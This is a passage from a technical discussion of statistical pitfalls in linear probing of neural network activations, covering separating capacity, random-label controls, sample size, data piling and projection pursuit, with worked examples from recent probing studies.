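Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations*, prove a general version of this. They measure separability by finding a half-space that contains every example of one class and as few of the other as possible. An affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a shift) leaves this measure unchanged if it keeps different points distinct. Standardising each coordinate to variance 1 is such a map, provided no coordinate is constant, so it can make a separating hyperplane easier to find but cannot make inseparable classes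 separable.

The margin does depend on the spread. Suppose activations have 100 directions with standard deviation 1 and 3,996 with standard deviation 0.01. The 100 large directions alone have a capacity of about 200, so they will almost never separate 400 examples with random labels. The small directions can, but for independent Gaussian coordinates they allow a margin of only about 0.03, compared with about 3 if their standard deviation were 1. To give every example a score of at least 1 with the correct sign, the weights on the small directions must be a hundred times as large as they would be with standard deviation 1.

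Rounding can create small directions of this kind. Rounding to bfloat16, a number format common in language models, can change a coordinate by up to about 0.4%. The outputs of the attention head above have rank 128 in exact arithmetic, but rounding each of the 4,096 coordinates adds small errors that point in many other directions. A probe with no limit on its weights could use those errors to fit random labels. So a low theoretical rank reliably constrains a probe only if something also prevents the probe from using tiny differences.

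### Gardner's capacity with a margin

The physicist Elizabeth Gardner calculated in 1988 how many random examples a hyperplane can separate when every example must lie at least a distance κ from it. For points with independent coordinates of variance 1, random labels and no bias, the capacity per coordinate in high dimensions is

α(κ) = 1 / ∫ (*t* + κ)² φ(*t*) d*t*, with *t* running from −κ to ∞,

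where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution. At κ = 0, the integral covers half of a distribution with variance 1, so it equals ½ and the capacity is 2, in agreement with Cover. Requiring a margin lowers the capacity quickly.

| Required margin κ | Examples per coordinate | Examples at *d* = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 8,192 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 3,937 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 2,128 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 820 |
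| 3 | 0.10 | 410 |

The unit of κ is the standard deviation of the points along any one direction. Unlike Cover's count, Gardner's formula depends on how the points are distributed.

A large margin can also arise by chance. The last row of the table implies that a hyperplane can typically separate 400 random points at width 4,096 with a margin of about 3, even when the labels are coin flips. For margins of 2 or more, the formula is close to 1/(1 + κ²), so the largest margin available by chance is about √(*d*/*N* − 1). Anyone who cites a wide margin as evidence for a concept therefore needs to compare it with the margin for random labels on the same activations. The formula is a poor substitute for that comparison because real activations usually vary much more in some directions than in others.

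### Why penalties and PCA lower a probe's capacity

A penalty on large weights changes which hyperplane the fitting method chooses, but it does not exclude any, because shrinking *w* and *b* by the same factor leaves the boundary in place. If the penalty keeps the length of *w* below *B*, the probe can give every example a score of at least 1 in the right direction only if the margin is at least 1/*B*. This requirement is weak when *B* is large, but for *B* = 1 and coordinates of variance 1, Gardner's formula gives a limit of 2,128 random examples at width 4,096, about a quarter of the capacity without a margin. Beyond this limit, some scores must fall below 1, and the probe may misclassify some examples even when a separating hyperplane exists.

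With a very strong penalty, logistic regression turns into the mean-difference probe. For balanced classes and a penalty of (λ/2)‖*w*‖² on the average loss, the fitted weights approach (μ₊ − μ₋)/(4λ) as λ grows, where μ₊ and μ₋ are the average activations of the two classes. When the labels are random, each training example's score contains a contribution of about *d* from the example itself and noise of about √(*Nd*) from all the others, so its sign is correct with probability about Φ(√(*d*/*N*)). With 4,096 examples in 4,096 independent coordinates, training accuracy on random labels is about 84%, compared with 100% for an unpenalised probe. But with 400 examples in the same 4,096 coordinates, even the mean-difference direction separates random labels perfectly about three times in four.

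A penalty also makes the fitted direction depend less on the particular examples. In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared ways of finding a concept's direction in language models, refitting each probe 20 times with part of the training data left out. The average cosine similarity between the refitted directions had a median of 0.81 for logistic regression with a preset penalty, 0.90 when the penalty was tuned on validation data, and 0.99 for the mean difference, though the mean difference was less accurate on new examples. The subsets shared most of their examples, so these figures probably overstate how closely directions from independent datasets would agree.

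Principal component analysis (PCA) limits capacity more directly. It finds the directions in which the activations vary most, and the researcher keeps only the first *k*. The probe then has *k* + 1 weights, including the bias, and a capacity of at most 2(*k* + 1). With 50 components, the capacity is at most 102 examples, and the chance of separating 400 examples with coin-flip labels is below one in 10⁵⁰. This calculation assumes the researcher chose *k* without looking at the labels.

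However, PCA selects directions by variance, not by relevance to the concept, so it may remove a concept that the network represents in a low-variance direction. Although success after PCA is better evidence than success at full width, failure after PCA is therefore only weak evidence about whether the activations contain the concept.

### How real signal extends separability

So far the labels have been random. If they instead depend on the activations, a hyperplane can usually separate more than 2*d* examples. Emmanuel Candès and Pragya Sur found the new threshold for logistic regression while studying when an unpenalised fit has a finite solution. No finite solution exists when the classes are separable.

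In their model, activations are Gaussian and each label is random, with a log-odds that is a linear function of the activation. The strength of the signal, γ, is the standard deviation of this log-odds. Let *X* be a standard normal variable, let *Y* be +1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−γ*X*)) and −1 otherwise, and let *Z* be another standard normal variable, independent of both. For balanced classes and a probe without a bias, the threshold is

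*h*(γ) = the minimum over *t* of E[max(0, *Z* − *tXY*)²].

When *N* and *d* are large, the examples are almost certainly separable if *d*/*N* is above *h*(γ) and almost certainly not if it is below. When there is no signal (γ = 0), the best *t* is 0 and *h* is ½, so the threshold is again *N* = 2*d*.

At γ = 2, numerical integration gives *h* ≈ 0.345, which puts the threshold at about 2.9 examples per coordinate. Even the best possible probe would predict only 78% of labels correctly, because the labels are partly random. At γ = 4, the best possible accuracy is 87% and the threshold is about 4.5 examples per coordinate. A probe at width 4,096 could then fit about 18,000 examples perfectly, including the labels that no probe could have predicted.

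This limits what we can conclude from a perfect fit beyond Cover's capacity. With 10,000 examples at width 4,096 and γ = 2, a hyperplane will almost certainly separate the labels, whereas it would almost never separate 10,000 coin-flip labels. The fit is therefore overwhelming evidence that the labels are related to the activations, but the relation may still be too weak for any probe to exceed 78% accuracy on new examples.

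### Separability in practice

Gao and colleagues tested how often real concepts are linearly separable, using six datasets that included movie-review sentiment, sarcastic headlines, hate speech, and true and false statements about cities. For each of 28 layers, they standardised the training activations and fitted linear SVMs with *C* set to 10⁴, 10⁶ and 10⁸. In 152 of the 168 dataset–layer pairs, at least one SVM made no training errors. The number of layers where this happened ranged from 22 for CounterFact, a set of factual statements, to all 28 for sarcasm. The test used the true labels and did not compare them with random ones.

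Many of the fits produced convergence warnings, so Gao and colleagues treat the result as a diagnostic signal rather than proof of separability. But a hyperplane that makes no errors proves that the training examples are separable, even if the solver gave a warning. A failed fit may only mean that the solver stopped too early, so the count of 152 is a minimum. A perceptron, a simpler method that adjusts its weights after each mistake, found a separating hyperplane for 144 pairs within 2,000 passes over the data. The maximum number of adjustments it can need grows with the inverse square of the margin, so small margins could explain why it succeeded less often.

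Gao and colleagues do not state *N*, *d* or the model for this test, but other details narrow them down. Of the models in the study, only Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-7B have 28 layers, and their widths are 3,584 and 3,072. The accuracies reported for the cities dataset are consistent with a test set of about 300 statements, which implies about 900 for training. With fewer examples than dimensions, every labelling is separable if the activations are in general position. The cities dataset is separable at 26 of the 28 layers, but we would expect the same result with random labels. The two failures need an explanation, either in the arrangement of the activations or in the solver.

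### Examples and coordinates in recent studies

The table compares the number of fitted examples, *N*, with the width for these results, Hong and Quan's study, and Saglam and colleagues' study of scientific abstracts. For Hong and Quan, *N* is 1,600, the number of examples used to fit each probe in cross-validation.

| Study and model | *N* | *d* | *N*/*d* | Coin-flip labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
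| Hong and Quan, Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 1,600 | 8,192 | 0.20 | All separable in general position |
| Gao and colleagues, cities, model with 28 layers | about 900 | 3,072 or 3,584 | 0.25–0.29 | All separable in general position |
| Hong and Quan, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 1,600 | 4,096 | 0.39 | All separable in general position |
| Saglam and colleagues, Mistral Small 3 | 31,000–40,000 | 5,120 | 6–8 | Practically never separable |
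| Saglam and colleagues, smallest GPT-2 | 31,000–40,000 | 768 | 40–52 | Practically never separable |

In the first three rows, training accuracy cannot distinguish a real concept from random labels. Hong and Quan avoid this problem by scoring their probes on held-out examples and adding a random-label control. In the last two rows, identical or low-rank activations would make chance separation even rarer.

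Gao and colleagues go further and argue that a probe's accuracy on new examples depends mainly on the ratio *N*/*d*, not on *N* itself. They varied *N* in 12 combinations of model, dataset and layer, and a predictor based on the ratio tracked the changes in accuracy with a median rank correlation of 0.86. But *d* was fixed within each combination, so the ratio and *N* always rose together. An experiment would have to vary *d* as well to separate their effects.

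## Random-label experiments: perfect fit in training, chance on new examples

Suppose we label 500 sentences by coin flip, fit a linear probe to the activations of 400 of them, and test it on the other 100. If the activations have 4,096 dimensions, Cover's count implies that the probe can normally fit all 400 training labels. Its expected accuracy on the other 100 sentences is 50%, because their labels are unrelated to anything in the training data.

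With the true labels, the training score would be the same, so only the held-out score can distinguish the two runs.

### Whole networks fitted to random labels

The best-known version of this experiment used entire networks instead of probes. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2017), Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues randomly relabeled the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten categories, and trained standard image classifiers on them. A small version of the Inception network reached 100% accuracy on the training images and just under 10% on test images, which is chance for ten categories. With the true labels, it also reached 100% on the training images, but it classified 86% to 89% of test images correctly.

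The network had about 1.6 million weights, far more than the number of training images. It could fit any labels, so limited flexibility could not explain why it did well on real ones. The same is true of a linear probe with more coordinates than examples, although its perfect fit follows from linear algebra alone.

### Random labels read from a trained network

Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, used random labels to measure how much a normally trained network retains about individual training examples. They trained a vision transformer, ViT-B/32, to sort the 1,281,167 training images of ImageNet into a thousand categories. They also gave each image one of 100,000 random labels, so about 13 images shared each label, and trained a single linear layer to predict these labels from the network's final features.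 The random labels did not affect the features, which the network learned only from the real categories.

By the end of training, the added layer predicted about 70% of the random labels correctly, compared with 0.001% for guessing. A similar layer attached after the first transformer block predicted almost none of them, while layers attached to later blocks predicted many more. When Becker and colleagues froze the network at its random starting weights and trained only the added layer, this layer failed to fit the labels. They conclude that the network had memorised a substantial part of its training set. In the language model RoBERTa-base, trained to classify questions from Yahoo! Answers, random-label accuracy peaked at layer 7 of 12.

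These results come from a different setting than a two-class probe on a few hundred sentences. ViT-B/32 produces 768-dimensional features, so a two-class probe on them has a separation capacity of 1,538 examples and could almost never separate coin-flip labels on a million images. The added layer had much more freedom because each of its 100,000 outputs had its own 768 weights. It failed when the network had random starting weights, but a probe with 400 examples and 768 coordinates could fit any labels even on an untrained network's features, as long as the 400 feature vectors were linearly independent.

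Dataset size also mattered in these experiments. On CIFAR-100, Becker and colleagues limited the added layer to 1,024 random labels and varied the number of images. The layer predicted the labels correctly only for small subsets, although a larger layer could reach 100% on all 50,000 images. In another experiment, they reassigned the random labels on every pass through the data, and accuracy stayed at chance because no image kept its label long enough for the layer to memorise it.

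### What learning theory can guarantee

Success on random labels also has a role in learning theory. For a set *H* of classifiers with outputs +1 and −1, the empirical Rademacher complexity on *N* examples is

*R* = E[ max over *h* in *H* of (1/*N*) Σ σᵢ*h*(*x*ᵢ) ],

where the σᵢ are fair coin flips. If we choose the best classifier in *H* for each set of flips, its training accuracy averages (1 + *R*)/2. Becker and colleagues quote a standard bound that uses this quantity. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training examples, every classifier in *H* satisfies

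held-out error ≤ training error + *R* + 3√(ln(2/δ) / (2*N*)).

If a hyperplane can fit every labelling of the training examples, *R* equals 1 and the right-hand side is greater than 1. An error rate can never exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. A probe may still work on new examples, because the bound covers every hyperplane, including the worst one that fits the training labels, while a researcher uses only the one that the fitting method selects.

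### Why a fit to coin flips does not carry over

The mean-difference direction shows why. As the previous section explained, each training example shifts its own score under this direction by about *d*, always towards the correct side, while the other examples add noise of about √(*Nd*).

With 400 examples and 4,096 coordinates, each training example shifts its own score toward its label by about 4,096, while the other examples add noise of about 1,280, so nearly every training example lands on the correct side. A new example wasn't used to fit the direction, so its score is only noise, which is as likely to be positive as negative.

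A probe trained on random labels can score above chance on the test set if the set contains copies of training sentences with the same labels, because the probe can get those right from memory. A test of generalisation therefore has to keep copies, and near-copies that share a label, on the same side of the train-test split.

### When the training labels leave a new point's class open

Cover called a new point ambiguous if two hyperplanes that both fit the training labels place it on opposite sides. The proof of his counting theorem already contains the number of such cases. Of the *C*(*N*, *d*) separable labellings of *N* points, exactly *C*(*N*, *d* − 1) allow a given new point to take either class. If we choose one of the separable labellings at random, the probability that the new point is ambiguous is therefore

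*C*(*N*, *d* − 1) / *C*(*N*, *d*).

For a probe with a bias, *d* + 1 again replaces *d*. When *N* and *d* are both large, the probability is close to 1 for *N* up to 2*d* and close to 1/(*N*/*d* − 1) for larger *N*. The table gives the values for a probe with 4,097 weights.

| Training examples *N* | Probability that a new point is ambiguous |
|---|---|
| up to 4,096 | 100% |
| 6,000 | practically 100% |
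| 8,194 | 98% |
| 8,600 | 91% |
| 12,291 | 50% |
| 20,485 | 25% |

The probability that the training labels determine the new point's class equals the probability that *N* − 1 coin tosses give exactly 4,096 heads, given that they give at most 4,096. With 6,000 examples, we expect about 3,000 heads, so getting 4,096 is extremely unlikely and the new point's class almost always remains ambiguous. Getting 4,096 becomes realistic only when the expected number of heads approaches 4,096, near *N* = 8,194.

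With fewer than 4,097 examples, the result holds for true labels as well as random ones. Suppose a probe separates 400 sentences. There is a vector *v* perpendicular to all 400 activations but not to a new sentence's activation. Adding a multiple of *v* to the probe's weights leaves every training score unchanged, and a large enough multiple, positive or negative, can give the new sentence's score either sign.

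In practice, fitting methods don't add such vectors. Taking the mean difference, training a linear SVM and fitting logistic regression with a squared-weight penalty all make *w* a weighted sum of training activations, so *w* has no component perpendicular to all of them. A probe can therefore do well on new examples even though each one is ambiguous.

### The held-out accuracy of a mean-difference probe

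A simple model shows how much data a probe needs. Suppose each activation is

*x* = *y*μ + *z*,

where *y* is the label, +1 or −1, and *z* is Gaussian noise with *d* independent coordinates of variance 1. The two classes are then round clouds of equal size, centred on μ and −μ. With *N*/2 training examples from each class, half the difference between the class averages is

*w* = μ + *e*,

where each coordinate of the error *e* has variance 1/*N*. We classify new examples by the sign of *w* · *x*. For a new example from the positive class, the score is *w* · μ + *w* · *z*. Once *w* is fixed, this score has a normal distribution with mean *w* · μ and standard deviation ‖*w*‖, so the probability that it is positive is Φ(*w* · μ / ‖*w*‖). The negative class gives the same result by symmetry.

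The error *e* has little effect on the numerator, because its coordinates mostly cancel when we multiply them by those of μ. So *w* · μ is about ‖μ‖². The denominator is different, because squared errors do not cancel. They add up to about *d*/*N*, so ‖*w*‖² is about ‖μ‖² + *d*/*N*. The held-out accuracy is therefore approximately

Φ(‖μ‖² / √(‖μ‖² + *d*/*N*)).

As *N* grows, accuracy on new examples approaches Φ(‖μ‖), the best any classifier can achieve in this model. A training example's score also includes a contribution from its own noise, which averages *d*/*N*, so training accuracy is approximately Φ(√(‖μ‖² + *d*/*N*)).

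The next table uses *d* = 4,096. We set ‖μ‖ = 2 for the true labels, so no classifier can exceed 98% accuracy on new examples, and μ = 0 for the coin-flip labels.

| *N* | Training, true labels | Training, coin flips | New examples, true labels | New examples, coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 72% | 50% |
| 400 | 99.99% | 99.9% | 86% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 99.8% | 97.9% | 92% | 50% |
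| 4,096 | 98.7% | 84% | 96% | 50% |
| 40,000 | 97.9% | 63% | 98% | 50% |

With 100 examples, training accuracy is nearly identical for true and random labels, but held-out accuracy differs by 22 percentage points. In the first four rows, a hyperplane can separate the training set perfectly under either labelling, even where the mean-difference probe makes a few mistakes. As *N* grows, training accuracy on the true labels falls slightly while held-out accuracy rises, because each example has less influence on the direction that classifies it.

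The noise in *w* is as large as the signal when *N* = *d*/‖μ‖², or 1,024 examples here. Weaker signals require more examples. For ‖μ‖ = 1, the best possible accuracy is 84%, but a mean-difference probe fitted to 100 examples would reach only about 56%. On 100 test examples, that is just over one standard deviation above chance, so a researcher could easily conclude, wrongly, that the activations contain no information about the labels.

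The formula assumes equal variance in all directions, which real activations do not have. If the noise has covariance matrix Σ, the same derivation gives

Φ(‖μ‖² / √(μᵀΣμ + tr(Σ²)/*N*)),

where tr(Σ²) is the sum of the squared variances along the principal directions. In the previous section's example, 100 directions had standard deviation 1 and the other 3,996 had standard deviation 0.01. If μ has length 2 and lies within the 100 large directions, tr(Σ²) is about 100, and 100 training examples give a held-out accuracy of 96% instead of 72%. A probe can therefore generalise well from far fewer examples than coordinates when most of the variance lies in a few directions.

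The formula also works reasonably well for a linear SVM when the clouds are round and *N* is much smaller than *d*. The training activations are then nearly perpendicular to one another and nearly equal in length, so the maximum-margin direction is close to the mean difference.

### False positives with few examples

Someone who looks only at training accuracy can mistake memorisation for a representation. In Sion's study of unchosen paths, several probes had to identify which of six candidate labels occupied a particular position on a path. The activations had 5,376 coordinates, and the probes had at most 2,625 training examples. They were right 80 to 93% of the time on the training examples, but only 24 to 31% on new families of worlds, where guessing would give 17%. The excess over chance may be real, but it is far smaller than the training scores suggest.

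Held-out scores can mislead too, especially when the test set is small or guessing is easy. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) trained two-layer nonlinear probes to read the answers to 12 word tasks from the activations of six language models. Each task had 60 to 95 inputs, such as countries whose capital the model had to name, and each input appeared in eight prompt templates. Nadaf put all eight versions of an input in either the training set or the test set, so the probes could not succeed by recognising an input from training.

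One of these tasks was to name an object's colour. Across the six models, the right answer was among a probe's top ten guesses for 82 to 88% of held-out cases. Identical probes trained on shuffled answers scored 88 to 99% on the same measure. The task had only about eight colours, so a probe could include nearly all of them in its ten guesses without using the activations. Random labels lead to 50% accuracy only when there are two balanced classes and one guess, so a held-out score should be compared with the chance level for its own test.

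A result on country capitals is weaker than its classification suggests. For Mistral Instruct, the probe scored 0.118, above Nadaf's threshold of 0.10, while the probe trained on shuffled answers scored 0.007. The test set had 18 of the 90 countries, each in eight templates, for a total of 144 activations. A score of 0.118 is 17 correct cases, which could come from as few as three countries. The layer was also chosen from 16 because it had the highest test score. The result could still be genuine, but a new set of countries would be a much better test than the existing 144 activations.

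### False negatives with few examples

A probe trained on scarce data can also miss information that other methods read easily. Nadaf compared the trained probes with the logit lens, which applies the model's own output layer to activations from earlier layers and needs no training. On the base version of Gemma-2, the logit lens placed the correct capital among its top ten tokens in 93% of cases at its best layer. The trained probe never did so for a held-out country at any of the 21 layers tested. The probe also never succeeded on held-out Spanish translations, past tenses or plurals, while the logit lens succeeded in 43%, 67% and 80% of cases, respectively.

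A likely explanation is that many correct answers for held-out inputs never appeared as training labels. The probe's possible outputs covered the model's whole vocabulary, and a probe trained only on other countries' capitals has no examples for the first token of a new capital. The model's output layer learned those tokens from far more text.

This weakens one of Nadaf's conclusions. Nadaf counts five combinations of task and model as invisible to every decoder tried, and treats them as the strongest evidence that a model can be steered towards answers that cannot be read from its activations. One of the five is synonyms in Mistral Instruct. But the trained probe scored at most 9% on synonyms in all six models, including the instruction-tuned Gemma-2, where the logit lens reached 24%, so the probe's failure on Mistral Instruct is weak evidence that the information is absent.

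Sion avoided a similar mistake by checking, before interpreting a failure to decode the unchosen path, whether the same kind of probe could identify the first state on the chosen path from 12 candidates, which it should be able to do. The first attempt scored 0.399, well below the preregistered requirement of 0.80, so Sion classified the result on the unchosen path as inconclusive.

A later analysis at a different layer varied the amount of training data. The probe identified the chosen state in 39.4% of cases with about 218 worlds, 62.1% with 421, and 75.2% with 852. After Sion collected more data and trained on 700 families of worlds, the probe reached 88.6% on new families. The activations all came from the same frozen model, so the rise cannot reflect a change in the model. A researcher who stopped at 218 worlds could have reported that the model represented its chosen path only weakly.

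### A comparison that reversed with more data

Studies often compare a probe with a simpler baseline, and the result can depend on the size of the training set. In *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate*, Ghorbani (2026) studied models that turn a sentence into a human movement by gradually removing noise. At each step, the model also estimates the finished movement. Ghorbani asked whether the activations revealed more about the finished movement than this estimate did.

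One test compared two predictors of how well balanced the body would be in the finished movement. The first was a linear probe on 512 activation coordinates. The second was a single number, the balance computed directly from the model's current estimate, with a simple calibration. Ghorbani scored both by *R*², the share of the variation in balance that a predictor explains.

In a pilot with 52 training prompts and 12 test prompts, the single number scored 0.832 and the probe scored 0.814. In the main study, with about 200 training prompts, the probe scored 0.850 and the single number scored 0.784. When Ghorbani varied the size of the training set, the probe began to outscore the single number somewhere between 52 and 100 prompts. The single number's score hardly changed because almost nothing in it was fitted to the data, while the probe had 512 weights to estimate. The pilot's 12 test prompts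 were also too few to establish which predictor was better.

The main study's result also left the question open, because the single number used only a small part of the model's estimate. Ghorbani therefore trained flexible predictors on the full estimate and on the activations, and tuned both in the same way. With 25 training prompts, the single number still scored highest, at 0.783, compared with 0.757 for the full estimate and 0.617 for the activations. With 200 prompts, the full estimate reached 0.889 and the activations 0.863. The method and the sample size therefore affected where the information seemed easiest to find.

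The number of rows in the dataset would not have revealed this problem. Each prompt produced 12 movements with 30 recorded frames each, so 25 prompts supplied up to 9,000 frames, far more than the 512 coordinates. But frames from the same prompt resemble one another, and the test used new prompts. For predictions about new prompts, the number of training prompts is a better measure of *N* than the number of frames. The same applies to sentences built from a few templates, or to many tokens from a few documents.

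Plotting held-out scores against training set size can show which differences are likely to last as the data grows. For predicting how fast a jumping body falls, predictors based on activations outscored those based on the estimate by 0.113 at 50 prompts, 0.076 at 100 and 0.075 at 186. Because this lead stopped shrinking, it is better evidence of a difference in the model than a lead at any single size. For predicting balance, the estimate did better, but its lead was still shrinking, from 0.060 at 100 prompts to 0.026 at 200, and Ghorbani notes that the activations might catch up with much more data.

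## Projections that separate noise

Many studies present their evidence for a representation as a plot. The researchers choose a direction *w* in activation space, compute the score *w* · *x* for every example, and draw a histogram with one colour per class, or a scatter plot if they use two directions. If the labels helped to choose the direction, separation in the plot has the same weakness as training accuracy, because the direction is a fitted probe without a threshold. The separation can still look convincing, partly because nobody seems to have trained a classifier.

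### A hundred points of noise

Suppose 100 points have 4,096 coordinates each, every coordinate is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution, and a coin flip gives each point a label *y*ᵢ of +1 or −1. We project the points onto

*w* = (1/*N*) Σ *y*ᵢ*x*ᵢ.

If the classes are equal in size, this is half the difference between their averages, so it is the mean-difference direction. As in the previous section, the score of a training point *x*ⱼ has two parts:

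*w* · *x*ⱼ = (1/*N*) *y*ⱼ‖*x*ⱼ‖² + (1/*N*) Σ *y*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ · *x*ⱼ), summed over all *i* other than *j*.

The first part comes from the point's product with itself. The squared length ‖*x*ⱼ‖² is a sum of 4,096 squares that average 1, so it is about 4,096. After division by 100, the first part is about +41 or −41, depending on the label. The second part sums the point's products with the 99 other points. Each product has mean zero and variance 4,096, so the sum has a standard deviation of √(99 × 4,096) ≈ 637, or 6.4 after division by 100. Variation in the squared lengths adds almost nothing to this spread.

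The histogram therefore has two clusters, centred near +41 and −41, each with a standard deviation of about 6.4. Their centres are about 82 units apart, or nearly 13 standard deviations.

A new point's score doesn't include the point's product with itself, so it is only noise, with the same standard deviation of 6.4. New points from both classes therefore form one cloud centred on zero, where the training plot had a gap.

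The same derivation gives a gap of 2√(*d*/*N*) standard deviations for any *N* and *d*, so the two classes in 400 points of noise in 4,096 dimensions would still appear 6.4 standard deviations apart. If the directions have unequal variances, *d* becomes tr(Σ)²/tr(Σ²), where Σ is the covariance matrix. This is about 100 for the earlier example with 100 large directions and 3,996 small ones, so the gap for 100 points is about 2. If those directions are the coordinate axes, standardising each coordinate before plotting brings the gap back to almost 13.

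*Direction-Projection-Permutation for High Dimensional Hypothesis Tests* (Wei, Lee and colleagues, 2013) gives a similar example with two samples of 50 points from the same Gaussian distribution in 1,000 dimensions. The samples looked well separated when projected onto a direction chosen by distance-weighted discrimination, a relative of the SVM. The paper also shows that the gap along a mean-difference direction of length 1 equals the distance between the two class averages. In our example, the averages of two groups of 50 points differ by a random amount with variance 0.04 in each coordinate. Over 4,096 coordinates, the squared differences add up to about 164, so the averages are about 12.8 apart.

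### Directions that send each class to one value

Projecting onto the mean-difference direction leaves some spread within each class. When there are more coordinates than examples, other directions remove that spread completely, and the histogram of projected training examples becomes two spikes, one per class. Statisticians call this data piling. Ahn and Marron (2010), in *The maximal data piling direction for discrimination*, showed that infinitely many directions produce data piling and that one of them places the spikes furthest apart.

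When the activations are linearly independent, a solution *w* of *Xw* = *y* gives every example a score equal to its label. All examples with the same label therefore project to the same point, which is called data piling. The piling is as exact for random labels as for true ones. Carmichael and Marron (2017), in *Geometric Insights into Support Vector Machine Behavior using the KKT Conditions*, give the condition for piling as *d* ≥ *N* − 1.

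A direction gives every member of a class the same score if it is perpendicular to all differences between members of that class. In the noise example, the differences within the two classes span 98 dimensions, which leaves 3,998 dimensions perpendicular to them. The maximal data piling direction is the part of the mean difference that lies in those 3,998 dimensions. For noise, the spikes along this direction are about 2√((*d* − *N* + 2)/*N*) apart, in units where new points have a standard deviation of 1. This is 12.6 in our example, compared with 12.8 for the mean difference, so removing all the spread within the classes barely narrows the gap. With 4,000 points instead of 100, the spikes would be only 0.3 apart.

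Linear discriminant analysis (LDA), a common way of drawing such plots, approaches the same direction. It looks for the direction with the largest ratio of variance between classes to variance within them. With enough examples, the solution is *S*⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋), where *S* is the covariance matrix within the classes and μ₊ and μ₋ are the class averages. When *d* exceeds *N* − 2, *S* has no inverse, and the ratio is infinite along any direction where the classes pile up at different values. A standard fix is to add a small constant α to the diagonal of *S*, which gives

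*w* = (*S* + α*I*)⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋).

Along a principal direction of *S* with variance λ, this formula multiplies the mean difference by 1/(λ + α). Where the within-class variance is zero, the factor is 1/α, which grows without limit as α shrinks towards zero. The directions with no spread then dominate, and *w* turns towards the maximal data piling direction, as Chang, Ahn and Jung (2021) note in *Double data piling leads to perfect classification*. As α grows, the factors become nearly equal and *w* turns towards the mean difference. In the noise example, an LDA plot therefore shows two distant spikes when α is small and two distant clouds when α is large.

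An SVM produces partial piling. Training examples exactly on its margin score +1 or −1, so they form spikes in a histogram of training scores. Carmichael and Marron prove that when *d* ≥ *N* − 1, the SVM direction can be viewed as a cropped version of the maximal piling direction.

Chang and colleagues describe piling as a possible sign of overfitting, since new examples do not land on the spikes. But the direction may still classify new examples well if the classes really differ. They also find a second direction, computed from the training data with a negative α, along which new examples pile up too. This result holds as the number of dimensions goes to infinity, if the classes differ in almost every coordinate and a few directions account for much of the variance. Training data can form two spikes for any labels, but two spikes in new data would be strong evidence that the classes differ.

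### Searching for a shape without labels

Noise can also appear structured even when no labels are used. Projection pursuit, an exploratory method, searches for directions along which the data look interesting, usually meaning that their distribution is far from a bell curve. A researcher who finds two humps along such a direction may conclude that the network sorts its inputs into two kinds.

The preference for non-Gaussian projections rests partly on a theorem that Persi Diaconis and David Freedman published in 1984. As *Quantitative asymptotics of graphical projection pursuit* (2008) summarises it, most one-dimensional projections of a large set of high-dimensional vectors are close to Gaussian if the vectors have nearly equal lengths and are nearly perpendicular to one another. *Approximation of projections of random vectors* (2009) proves a version with explicit error bounds for projections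 onto several dimensions, such as scatter plots.

If the points are fixed and the direction is chosen at random, the scores of any two points are approximately normal, with a correlation equal to the cosine of the angle between them. When all the angles are close to 90 degrees and the lengths are nearly equal, the scores behave like independent draws from one normal distribution, so their histogram is a bell curve.

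A random projection can hide real structure. In the previous section's model, a classifier can reach 98% accuracy on new examples when the two classes are centred on μ and −μ with ‖μ‖ = 2. But along a random direction in 4,096 dimensions, the two centres are typically only about 0.06 standard deviations apart.

The theorem covers most directions, but a search looks for the exceptions. Bickel, Kur and Nadler (2018), in *Projection pursuit in high dimensions*, asked which shapes a search could find in Gaussian noise with independent coordinates of equal variance. The answer depends on the limit of *d*/*N* as both numbers grow:

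- If *d*/*N* tends to infinity, some projection approximates any distribution whatever.
- If *d*/*N* tends to a finite positive number, some non-Gaussian shapes are possible and others are not.
- If *d*/*N* tends to zero, all projections are asymptotically Gaussian.

Linear algebra explains the first case. To give the points any chosen scores *c*₁, …, *c*_N, we solve *Xw* = *c* instead of *Xw* = *y*. For noise, the shortest solution has a squared length of about ‖*c*‖²/(*d* − *N*). If this is less than 1, adding a vector perpendicular to all the points brings the length of *w* up to 1 without changing any score. A unit vector can therefore produce any histogram of scores with a mean square up to about *d*/*N* − 1. As *d*/*N* tends to infinity, this limit also tends to infinity.

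For 100 points in 4,096 dimensions, the limit on the mean square is about 40, compared with 1 along an ordinary direction. Projections within that limit can have two humps, five humps or a flat distribution. For scatter plots, *Kurtosis-based projection pursuit for matrix-valued data* (2021) cites a result by Pires and Branco that when *d* ≥ *N* − 1, any arrangement of *N* points in the plane appears as some projection of the data, up to stretching, shearing and shifting, so some projection of the 100 noise points would form a ring or the outline of a letter.

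The theorem is about noise, so a projection with clusters would exist even for cells that did not differ at all. *Projection Pursuit with Applications to scRNA Sequencing Data* (2019) wrongly takes the theorem to mean that if cell types differ in gene expression, some projection will display the clusters.

When *N* is comparable to *d* or larger, a suitable direction may exist but be hard to find. Zhou and Montanari (2022), in *High-Dimensional Projection Pursuit*, studied which shapes projections can take in this regime. Huang, Sellke and Sun (2026), in *Algorithmic threshold for high-dimensional projection pursuit I*, characterised exactly which shapes a large class of algorithms, including many gradient-based ones, can find in Gaussian noise. If one of these algorithms finds a shape outside this set, that suggests real structure, because it would not have found the shape in noise. When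 there are far fewer points than coordinates, solving one system of linear equations is enough to find a suitable direction.

These results assume equal variance in every direction, which real activations lack. If most of the variance lies in a few directions, a chosen shape may exist only along directions where the activations barely vary. The shape would then be tiny compared with the overall spread of the data, but a reader would not notice because plotting software usually rescales the axes to fill the page. Restricting the search can limit the shapes that projections of noise produce. Bickel and colleagues show that if a projection may use only a few of the coordinates, all projections of the noise are asymptotically Gaussian. *Search Dimension in Unlabeled Projection Pursuit* (2026) instead studies confining the search to a subspace when the observation model implies that the remaining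 directions contain only noise.

### How the direction was chosen

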